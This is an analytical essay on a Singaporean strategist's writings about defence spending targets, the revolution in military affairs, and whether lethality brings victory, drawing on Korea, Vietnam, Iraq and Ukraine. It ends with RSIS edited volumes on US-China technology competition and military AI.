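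He took the American complaint seriously. According to figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Japan had kept to an unofficial ceiling of 1 per cent until 2020, while South Korea had gone from 4 per cent in 1990 to between 2 and 3 per cent. Taiwan's share had fallen from 5.22 per cent to 1.74 per cent in 2018, although Taiwan arguably faced a threat to its existence. Malaysia and Indonesia had both dropped below 1 per cent. Loo accepted that a larger budget can deter enemies and reassure allies, and that 5 per cent might be affordable.

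Singapore had usually spent between 3 and 5 per cent of GDP on defence and exceeded 5 per cent only in 1998 and 1999. Loo does not discuss those two years, but they suggest another problem with the measure. The Asian financial crisis shrank Singapore's economy in 1998, so defence would have taken a larger share even if the budget had stayed the same. The percentage is a better measure of the burden on an economy than of military strength. Japan regularly modernised its forces on about 1 per cent, partly because 1 per cent of such a large economy was several times Singapore's defence budget.

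Loo's own objections concern waste. Armed forces add needless complexity to weapons ("gold-plating"), and arms companies with idle factories may offer bribes to win orders. He cites procurement scandals in the United States, Malaysia and China, and notes that Singapore has had corruption too. These cases show that money can be wasted, but not that a 5 per cent target would make the waste worse. Malaysia was spending far less than that share when the scandal over its Scorpene submarines happened.

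Loo instead proposes starting with a country's strategic environment, identifying the threats and checking whether existing forces can meet them. He admits that this is difficult, because the environment keeps changing and each service tends to see its own shortages as the most urgent. A navy officer in charge of the armed forces, for example, will probably want more ships. For America's allies and partners, Loo recommends forces that can operate with the US military and specialised capabilities that fill its gaps.

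That advice may conflict with his starting point. A small state may need different capabilities for its own defence from those the American military lacks, and a force designed to complement American power is much less useful if the Americans do not come. In 2023 Loo took seriously South Korean and Japanese doubts about American promises, and those doubts apply here too.

NATO governments met in The Hague two weeks after Loo's paper and agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, up from the old guideline of 2 per cent. ISSI, a research institute in Islamabad, links the increase to the war in Ukraine and rising tensions with Russia and China. Core defence accounts for 3.5 percentage points, which NATO ties to the forces its members have agreed to provide. The remaining 1.5 points cover areas such as infrastructure and civil resilience. SIPRI considered the pledge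 mainly a political message, but one with serious consequences for national budgets.

NATO governments and Loo disagree about what a spending figure is for. Members of an alliance promise to defend one another, so each is tempted to leave the expense to the rest, and a common figure makes it easy to see who is falling short. Loo is concerned with a single government planning its own forces, and thinks its budget should follow from that plan. NATO links its figure to agreed forces, which answers part of his criticism, although a uniform percentage is unlikely to match what each member needs. Loo offers no other way to detect free-riding, which he concedes has been a problem in Asia.

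The case for a common figure is weaker in Asia, where the United States has separate treaties with several countries and no equivalent of NATO. Singapore has no mutual defence treaty with Washington. But The Strategist's *Beyond the percentage*, an Australian argument for a better measure that appeared shortly before Loo's, concedes that a single figure is easy to understand and can help a government win domestic support for higher spending.

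Debt limits what any defence spending target can achieve. According to RSIS (2026), Britain already spends about 8 per cent of its budget on interest, more than on defence, and Japan's public debt is more than twice the size of its economy. Defence spending can therefore strain the economies of larger states as well as small ones.

*Defence spending alone may not translate into better capabilities* (The Star, 2026) reported that by May 2026 Hegseth was praising Asian partners for their response to a lower American target of 3.5 per cent. At the same summit, Singapore's defence minister took a position close to Loo's, arguing that money must produce "real capabilities". He stressed consistent spending, because pilots and sailors take years to train and a scientific community takes even longer to build. This also supports some kind of long-term spending commitment, since such training would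 be hard to sustain if the budget rose and fell with each new assessment of the threat.

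## Military technology and success in war

Loo objected to the 5 per cent target, arguing that a bigger budget does not guarantee a more capable force. Over the previous two decades he had also asked whether a more capable force is more likely to win. Much of this work concerns the revolution in military affairs (RMA), which had many supporters in the American armed forces after the 1991 Gulf War.

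### What the revolution promised

Loo described the RMA in *New Problems, New Answers?*, a paper he wrote around the end of 2005 for a symposium in Tokyo. He cited many writers as believing that a revolution was under way, including Bill Owens, a retired American admiral, and the scholar Eliot Cohen. He also listed Michael O'Hanlon, who in fact doubted that most military technology was advancing fast enough to justify the claim.

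Advocates argue that a network of sensors can find the enemy's important assets and track them continuously, giving every friendly commander the same nearly complete picture of the battlefield while the enemy's picture becomes more confused. They call this information dominance. Precision weapons can then destroy a target with a single shot. Joint operations connect the army, navy and air force, so any ship, aircraft or battery within range can fire at a target that another service has found. A force with these capabilities can destroy the few targets that matter most, often from beyond the range of the enemy's weapons, without having to wear down a whole army. A small force might therefore defeat a much larger one.

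Good evidence supported parts of this. Loo wrote for RSIS in July 2005 that whole squadrons of heavy bombers could not be sure of destroying a target in the Second World War, but one aircraft with one weapon now almost could. American-led forces had also beaten Iraq's large army quickly in both 1991 and 2003. The label has since faded, but The Strategy Bridge's *Conflict Realism* describes a school of "futurists" who still expect technology to make war more precise, cheaper and less destructive.

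Singapore's shortage of soldiers gave it more reason than most countries to want this to be true. The SAF adopted a doctrine of "integrated warfare" in 1994 and built a fibre-optic and microwave network across the island to link its air and naval surveillance. By the time of Loo's paper, it had held its first networked exercise at brigade level. The SAF also wanted the source codes of the weapons it bought so that it could adapt missiles to its own aircraft and ships. American restrictions on these codes were a constant irritation, and Israel's willingness to share them helped it sell weapons to Singapore.

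### Why it might not suit Singapore

Loo doubted that the SAF's organisation could make full use of the new technology. Armed forces are hierarchies with central control and specialised staffs, but a network works best when information moves freely. He cited the historian Martin van Creveld's account of Vietnam, where messages clogged American signals networks that could barely separate urgent messages from trivial ones. The SAF called its concept "integrated knowledge-based command and control". Loo suspected that the words "command and control" reflected a reluctance to loosen the hierarchy, though he warned against reading too much into a name. Some SAF officers were already arguing for a flatter organisation.

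He thought conscription might be an even harder problem. Singaporean men then served two years full-time, followed by ten years in the reserve with up to 40 days of training a year. Loo asked whether this was enough to learn networked operations, and feared that the SAF would split into a "smart" active force and a "dumb" reserve. In the same paper, he counts Singapore's well-educated and computer-literate population among its advantages, which partly answers his question. Much also depends on the equipment, since a good network can make a soldier's job easier.

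Weapons were also becoming more expensive. Loo cited an estimate that the cost of combat aircraft rose by about 10 per cent a year from one generation to the next, which would double the price roughly every seven years. States could therefore afford fewer aircraft over time. His example was Singapore's purchase of 12 F-15SG fighters to replace its A-4SU and F-5E fleets. The example proved less stark than it looked, because Singapore ordered 12 more in 2007 and one F-15SG can do far more than one F-5E. But rising costs were still a problem for a country whose defence budget was less than 2 per cent of America's.

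Finally, Loo feared that the RMA would produce a force that excelled at wars that were becoming less likely. Of 57 major armed conflicts between 1990 and 2001, only three were between states. Soldiers were more likely to keep the peace, help after disasters or guard buildings against terrorists, and much of this work requires restraint instead of firepower. The SAF sent more than 1,200 people to help after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 and flew about 250 missions with ordinary military aircraft. Loo conceded, however, that this seemed to weaken the case for specialised training, although the SAF later made one of its divisions responsible for such missions.

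This last doubt is the weakest of the four. Singapore has reason to prepare for an invasion even if one is unlikely, because it could end the country's independence. A force equipped for war can also do other work, as the tsunami operation showed, but one equipped only for relief could not repel an invader.

### A force too small to frighten anyone

In the July 2005 commentary for RSIS, Loo expected the RMA to reduce the number of American personnel in Asia well below 100,000, because a transformed force would need fewer people, ships and aircraft. Governments had long treated the presence of about 100,000 personnel as proof of Washington's commitment to the region.

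Military planners would understand that the smaller force was just as dangerous, because it could find and destroy almost anything. Loo was less sure that voters would. A network of sensors looks less daunting than an aircraft carrier from the Vietnam era, even if the network matters more. In an accidental war, a public that underestimates the other side may push its leaders harder towards fighting.

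Loo gives no evidence that voters judge military power in this way. North Korea, which he names as the clearest challenger to the United States, also has no competitive elections. But the idea follows from his theory, and it identifies a real difficulty with using high technology as a deterrent, because adversaries must notice a capability before it can deter them. Loo also warned that a smaller force would have too few soldiers for guerrilla wars like those in Iraq and Afghanistan.

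### Battles that do not end wars

Even a force that wins every battle may not win the war. In *‘We Band of Brothers….’* (RSIS, 2007), Loo treated the revolution in military affairs (RMA) as the latest version of an old hope that one weapon or method could defeat an enemy quickly. This had sometimes happened, as in 1066, when the Battle of Hastings decided who would rule England because the English were fighting to keep Harold as king and Harold was killed. But England won at Crécy, Poitiers and Agincourt and still lost the Hundred Years' War to France.

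Loo offered several reasons why battles had become less decisive. Modern soldiers fight for a nation or an ideology, which survives the death of a leader. Commanders no longer share a drink after a battle and accept the result. Mass armies can also replace their losses, as Napoleon's did. These points help explain modern wars, but the last two cannot explain the Hundred Years' War, which ended more than three centuries before Napoleon. Agincourt also had political value, because it helped Henry V win recognition as heir to the French throne in 1420, though this gain was later lost.

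Iraq was Loo's main evidence against the RMA. American-led forces crushed the Iraqi army in 2003 and then faced an insurgency and civil violence. He concluded that the RMA might create "a much more efficient killing machine" without making a force better at achieving political aims. According to *The U.S. Armed Forces' View of War*, American forces were also moving away from technical formulas such as "network-centric warfare", and their 2007 counterinsurgency manual put people at the centre of war.

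The historian Cathal Nolan also doubts that battles decide wars. According to the Hoover Institution's review of his work, he attributes victory to equipment, economic strength and the stamina for a long war. Loo puts more weight on soldiers' belief in their cause. The difference matters to a defence ministry because it can buy factories and stockpiles.

Loo published *Decisive Battle, Victory, and the Revolution in Military Affairs* in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in April 2009. He later cited it for his definition of strategic effectiveness, a force's ability to achieve the state's aims in peace and war, and for the claim that a stubborn side can outlast an enemy with better technology. RSIS lists the article without an abstract, and Loo's later citations give his conclusions but not the evidence for them.

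In the same year he edited *Military Transformation and Strategy: Revolutions in Military Affairs and Small States*. The book appears as *Transformation and Military Operations* in RSIS's listing and as *Military Transformation and Operations* in a later biography of Loo. According to its publisher, Routledge, most writing on the RMA dealt with American problems, and the book was meant to give smaller powers a framework of their own. Its three parts cover strategy and war, military operations, and the obstacles to change. Loo wrote the introduction and Cohen wrote the first chapter.

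Domingo (2014), in *The RMA Theory and Small States*, argued that RMA theory's relevance to a small state depends on the strategy that state chooses. A country that plans to stop an attacker at sea or in the air needs sensors and precision weapons more than one that plans to resist an occupation with guerrillas. This helps explain why the RMA appealed to Singapore.

Loo also wrote chapters on the revolution in military affairs for a Finnish defence university book (2007) and a volume on international security (2010). His chapter "The (Over)Promise of Modern Technology" appeared in Bitzinger's *Emerging Critical Technologies and Security in the Asia-Pacific*.

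### Deciding what to buy

Loo made his fullest published argument about technology in *The Challenges Facing 21st Century Military Modernization*, a 2020 article in PRISM, a journal of the US National Defense University. He began by discussing the popularity of lethality, the capacity to find and destroy enemy forces. In 2019 Singapore's defence ministry promised a force "more lethal in all domains", and the public summary of America's 2018 defence strategy used "lethal" or "lethality" 16 times in 11 pages.

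Loo wanted planners to start by asking who might threaten Singapore and why. The answer comes partly from history. Indonesian marines bombed MacDonald House in Singapore in March 1965, and Malaysian politicians have occasionally threatened to end the agreements that supply Singapore with water. The bombing still caused tension in 2014, when Indonesia named a warship after two of the bombers and Singapore's defence minister said this would "re-open old wounds".

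Planners must also ask how geography affects the threat and the likely fighting. Loo stresses that geography, like history, is open to interpretation. Singapore is a small island, but its former diplomats have argued in public about how far a small state must defer to larger ones.

The remaining question is what capabilities the country needs. Its options are limited by cost and by diplomacy, since a government can buy only from states willing to sell to it. Singapore has bought almost entirely from the United States, NATO members and countries with compatible technology. Loo adds that what a force trains for may differ from what it does. The SAF has never fought a war to defend Singapore, but it has joined peacekeeping missions and provided disaster relief as far away as the United States. He recalls a young pilot, about to train on the F-15SG, who asked how he would be relevant if terrorists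 were the main threat.

If the F-15SG helps to deter an attack, it serves its purpose even if it never fires a weapon. The number of relief missions is therefore a poor measure of how much a country needs fighter aircraft.

Loo gives two examples from the 1990s of purchases that did not make sense. Thailand bought a helicopter carrier, although it is hard to imagine a threat that would require one, and has used the ship only for disaster relief. Malaysia bought American F/A-18 and Russian MiG-29 fighters at the same time, which made it harder for its air force to operate as a unified whole and created what Loo calls "a logistical nightmare".

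The Malaysian example is stronger than the Thai one, because two incompatible supply chains are a burden whatever the threat. The Thai example fits poorly with Loo's other views. He says no answer to his questions is ideal for everyone, since threats depend on how policymakers see their own history and geography. If so, an outsider needs to know what worried Thai planners before calling the carrier a mistake. Loo also wants forces to suit the work they do, and the carrier has at least been useful after disasters.

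### Lethality and victory

Loo supported his central claim with wars in which the more lethal side failed. He had given the casualty figures a year earlier in an RSIS commentary. In Korea, more than a million North Korean and Chinese soldiers died, against fewer than 300,000 South Korean and United Nations troops killed or missing. In Vietnam, 1.1 million communist fighters died, against 300,000 American and South Vietnamese. In Afghanistan in the 1980s, about 57,000 mujahideen and 13,000 Soviet soldiers died in combat. The PRISM article adds the American-led wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

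Deaths are a rough measure of lethality, because they also depend on how many losses a government is willing to accept. Loo's Afghan comparison omits the Afghan government troops who fought beside the Soviet army, although he counts local allies in the other two wars.

Korea does not fit the argument well. The United Nations force failed to unite the country, but it achieved its original aim of saving South Korea. Loo writes that a non-nuclear force deters by denying an attacker what it wants, and by that standard American firepower worked. In Afghanistan, the weaker side also had technology, because the United States supplied the mujahideen with Stinger missiles that threatened Soviet helicopters. Loo also chose wars that the stronger side failed to win. A fuller test would include wars such as the 1991 Gulf War, in which superior technology helped to drive Iraq out of Kuwait within weeks.

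These wars therefore show that technology is not sufficient for success, but they do not show that it matters little. Loo mostly accepts this, and calls lethality a necessary condition of strategic effectiveness. In 2019 he wrote that wars "are won by stubbornness and obduracy", but he later wrote more carefully in PRISM that they "are sometimes won" that way.

How much technology helps depends on the aim. Better weapons can expel an army from a country, but they cannot easily create a government that its people will defend, which was the problem in Saigon and Kabul. Singapore's main military aim, stopping an invasion, is closer to the aim in Kuwait than to the aim in Vietnam, so lethality is probably worth more to the SAF than most of Loo's examples suggest.

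Loo argued that these losing powers lacked sound strategy, which has three preconditions. The political stake must be so important that both leaders and the public accept the need for force. The country must commit enough resources, with "no half measures". Leaders and military planners must also agree on how force will produce the political result they want. Loo admitted that this is difficult, because leaders disagree, the public may not follow them, and war has unintended consequences even when the plan is good.

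The last precondition is the most useful, because planners can check it before a war starts. Before the war in Iraq, they could have asked how defeating the army would produce a stable government. The demand for full commitment is more doubtful, because a government facing a nuclear power may have good reasons to hold back. The United States limited the Korean War partly to avoid a wider war with China and the Soviet Union.

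### Evidence from Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began a long war between two states with modern weapons. The American scholar Stephen Biddle argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that new technology had not revolutionised the fighting. Some offensives broke through and others stalled, although the weapons were similar. Biddle attributed the difference largely to how well each side used cover, dispersed its forces and prepared its defences.

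Small drones then became much more important. In early 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also found that drones worked best when combined with artillery. This finding fits Biddle's view better than the percentage alone does.

The war in Ukraine supports Loo's main argument. Ukraine kept fighting although many observers had expected it to collapse within days, and precision weapons did not give either side the quick victory that the RMA was supposed to bring. But Ukraine's will to fight would have mattered much less without foreign weapons and intelligence, and the long competition to produce shells and drones fits Nolan's emphasis on industry.

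Several of Loo's doubts from 2005 look weaker as a result. War between states did not disappear, some of the most effective precision weapons turned out to be cheap, and newly mobilised civilians learned to use them. A conscript army may therefore find this kind of technology easier to adopt than the expensive networks Loo had in mind.

### Strategic Currents and artificial intelligence

Loo's recent books on technology are edited volumes in the RSIS series *Strategic Currents* and contain little of his own writing on artificial intelligence (AI). In the PRISM article, AI appears only in a list of technologies he quotes from the American defence strategy.

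In the introduction to the 2024 volume *Strategic Currents*, Loo and his co-editor James Char discuss competition between China and the United States. They describe a trade war that became a struggle for dominance in AI, 5G telecommunications and the advanced chips on which both depend. They say that American export controls have slowed China without stopping it, since Huawei still produced an advanced chip for its phones. They also note that China proposed its own framework for governing AI in 2023. They ask what Beijing has learned from the new weapons and the sanctions in the Ukraine war, but they do not answer this or discuss how AI might change fighting.

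The other chapters deal more with technology policy than with the use of technology in battle. Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that Southeast Asian states can help balance China and the United States. Adrian Ang explains American fears that China's civilian technology will strengthen its armed forces, and describes the ban on exporting AI chips to China. Muhammad Faizal and Sarah Teo warn that the region may divide between Chinese and American digital standards, with Laos likely to remain tied to Huawei. An Indian review of *Strategic Currents* called the book "timely and empirically grounded".

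Loo's colleague Michael Raska has dealt more directly with military AI. Raska (2019) wrote in *Singapore's Approach to Military Modernization* that the SAF would rely increasingly on AI and robotics, and that these raise questions about how much humans will take part in future wars. He thought Singapore was good at joining systems but less good at inventing new ways to fight. His conclusion that technology alone does not guarantee successful innovation is close to Loo's view of the RMA.

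The 2025 volume that Loo and Cheong edited deals with identity and national cohesion rather than weapons. Its subjects include far-right extremism, Hindu nationalism and the "woke movement".

Loo and Damien Cheong returned to technology in March 2026 with RSIS's *Strategic Currents*, which covers AI, autonomous systems, quantum computing, surveillance and cybersecurity, and their effects on defence planning and the balance of power in Southeast Asia. RSIS lists chapters by Helena Yixin Huang on AI and cybercrime, Faizal on regional cooperation in cybersecurity, and Alvin Chew on energy security. The list is incomplete and includes nothing by Loo, so it does not show whether he wrote about AI in the book.
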